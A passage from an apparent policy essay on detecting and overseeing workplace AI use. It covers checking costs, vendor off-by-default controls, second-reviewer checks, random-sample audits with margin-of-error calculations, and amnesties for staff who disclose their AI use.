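Here c is the cost of checking, h is the chance of a serious error, q is the chance that someone else finds it, and L is the penalty. Suppose a lawyer would spend $300 worth of time reading the cited cases, the chance of an error is 20%, the other side would find it half the time, and the penalty is $5,000. The expected penalty without checking is $500, so checking is worth the $300.

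Now suppose a benefits official needs $50 worth of time to read a claimant's whole file instead of the summary. The chance of a serious omission is again 20%, but only one in 100 omissions would be discovered. The expected penalty is $10, so the official has little reason to read the file. The penalty would have to exceed $25,000 for reading it to be worth the official's time.

Rickman's care records showed that a summary can play down someone's needs without containing a false sentence. Claimants would be more likely to notice this if they received both the summary and the file, though many would not have the time or training to compare them.

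### Duties on software vendors

A council that buys a word processor can require the vendor to announce new AI features in advance, deliver them switched off, log their use and let administrators decide who gets them. These controls do not depend on a receptionist recognizing that her autocomplete is AI, and one vendor's decision to provide them reaches thousands of offices at once.

Notifying an administrator about a new AI feature is a weak safeguard on its own, because the administrator may not read the notice. If the feature is off by default, somebody has to turn it on, and that decision leaves a record.

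Vendors already provide part of what this kind of oversight needs. West Midlands Police could switch Copilot off, but did so only after the false match had become a scandal. Vendors designed many of their usage figures to measure adoption, so a buyer interested in oversight should ask for different data, such as whether the user accepted a suggestion.

The US government is a large enough customer to set such terms. Its main guidance on buying AI is memorandum M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, the memorandum applies to solicitations issued from about the start of October 2025 and tells agencies to determine at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI.

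But the National Law Review notes that the memorandum does not cover commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor. OMB dropped a similar exclusion from its inventory rules in 2024. An agency may therefore have to report that its staff use a word processor's AI to draft letters, even though the memorandum's purchasing guidance does not cover the word processor.

The exclusion is practical because a full review of every office program would be slow and a small agency has little power to negotiate. A standard clause for the whole government would avoid both problems.

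Even a good contract covers only the software the employer buys. If the council keeps the summary button off, some staff may paste the same file into a chatbot on their phones. An early decision about the software's impact would also miss the loan officer who starts relying on summaries months after the purchase. Whether notice and off-by-default settings reduce unrecorded use overall remains untested.

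### Checks on every high-stakes decision

An organization can list the decisions that could seriously harm someone, such as refusing a benefit or rejecting a job applicant, and check each one whether or not anybody suspects AI was used. For example, a second official could read the original file and reach a conclusion before seeing the first official's decision.

Courts already do something similar with expert witnesses. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 lets a judge exclude unreliable expert testimony, whatever the cause, and the *Ledoux* judge used it against the expert with the invented articles. In the West Midlands case, a rule requiring someone to verify every factual claim in a report on banning supporters would have led that person to check West Ham's fixture list.

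These checks also catch human mistakes. Doctors who wrote discharge notes by hand often left out the same items as the AI drafts did.

A second reviewer may help little if both reviewers rely on the same flawed summary. If each misses two-thirds of errors, as the doctors in Biro's study did, and their misses are independent, 44% of errors get past both. With a shared summary, the figure could stay close to 67%.

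The main weakness of checking each decision is the staff time it takes. California's unemployment agency stopped payments on 1.1 million claims after using a fraud-scoring tool. A check on each claim would have applied even if nobody had called the tool AI, but at ten minutes a claim, the checks would have taken about 183,000 hours, a year's work for more than 100 people. Organizations would have to limit the checks to a short list of decisions, and would then miss small harms that add up, such as a slightly discouraging phrase in thousands of routine letters.

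### Auditing a random sample

Checking a few hundred of those claims would have cost far less. About 55% of the claims later proved legitimate, so a random sample of 200 would have included roughly 110 legitimate ones.

An audit of AI use can work the same way. The auditor draws decisions at random from a complete list and interviews whoever made each one, with the document in front of them. The auditor shows pictures of the features instead of asking about "AI", asks where particular sentences came from, and then compares the answers with software logs and earlier drafts.

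Suppose an invented benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year. Auditors examine 200 and find that 30 involved AI use missing from the office's records, an estimate of 15%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the range is 10% to 20%, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 decisions a year. If the auditors took many such samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the share their methods can detect.

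The true share could be higher, because an official who read an AI summary on a personal phone and denies it may leave no evidence. If interviews, logs and drafts together detect only 60% of unrecorded use, the real figure is 25%, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

How auditors choose cases also affects the margin of error. Suppose they pick 20 officials and examine ten decisions by each. If every official uses AI either always or never, nine of each official's ten decisions add no information, and the margin grows to about 16 points.

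A sample of 200 is also too small to reliably catch rare, catastrophic AI errors. If one decision in 1,000 contains such an error, the sample has about an 18% chance of including one. And the audit cannot sample a decision that was never made, as when an email filter hides a complaint and nobody opens a case.

To establish whether AI changed anything, and not just that it was used, the office would also need other officials to decide some of the sampled cases again without the AI output.

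The closest real examples are GAO's audit of the IRS inventory and the Dutch auditors' survey of government AI systems. Both are good evidence that outside auditors uncover unrecorded systems by asking questions, but neither sampled individual decisions.

### Approved tools and amnesties

An audit interview is more useful if people can answer honestly without losing their jobs. An employer could offer an amnesty, promising not to punish past AI use that staff report by a certain date. The amnesty would probably need an exception for serious harm, such as a leak of medical records, and a plan for correcting any faulty decisions it uncovers.

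Courts also sometimes reward candor. The lawyer who used Copilot for editing explained what had happened, and his side offered to repay fees and give $5,000 to legal aid. The judge imposed no formal sanction. Renfer's evasions counted against him. But both men explained themselves after an opponent or a judge had found the errors, so their cases are weak evidence on whether an amnesty would lead people to disclose hidden use.

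An amnesty also has limits, whatever staff are promised. The receptionist cannot report AI use she has never recognized, and staff who expect another amnesty next year may wait until then to report theirs.

Some employees find their own AI tools because their employer supplies none. A good approved tool should attract some of that use and bring it into the employer's logs. It will do less to reveal AI use by people who hide it because they fear that colleagues will think them lazy.

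The available figures do not show how large the effect is. The 47-country study found less misuse where a policy guided the use of generative AI than where employers banned it, but it compared policies, not tools.

An approved tool can still be inaccurate. Legal research systems that look up sources before answering produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer systems may do better, but a lawyer who trusts a tool because the firm bought it could check its output less carefully.

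An employer could measure how an approved tool affects the use of unapproved chatbots by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of its departments first. After three months, it could compare unapproved use in the two halves through browser records and confidential interviews. The interviews are necessary because a drop in recorded use could also mean that people had switched to their phones.
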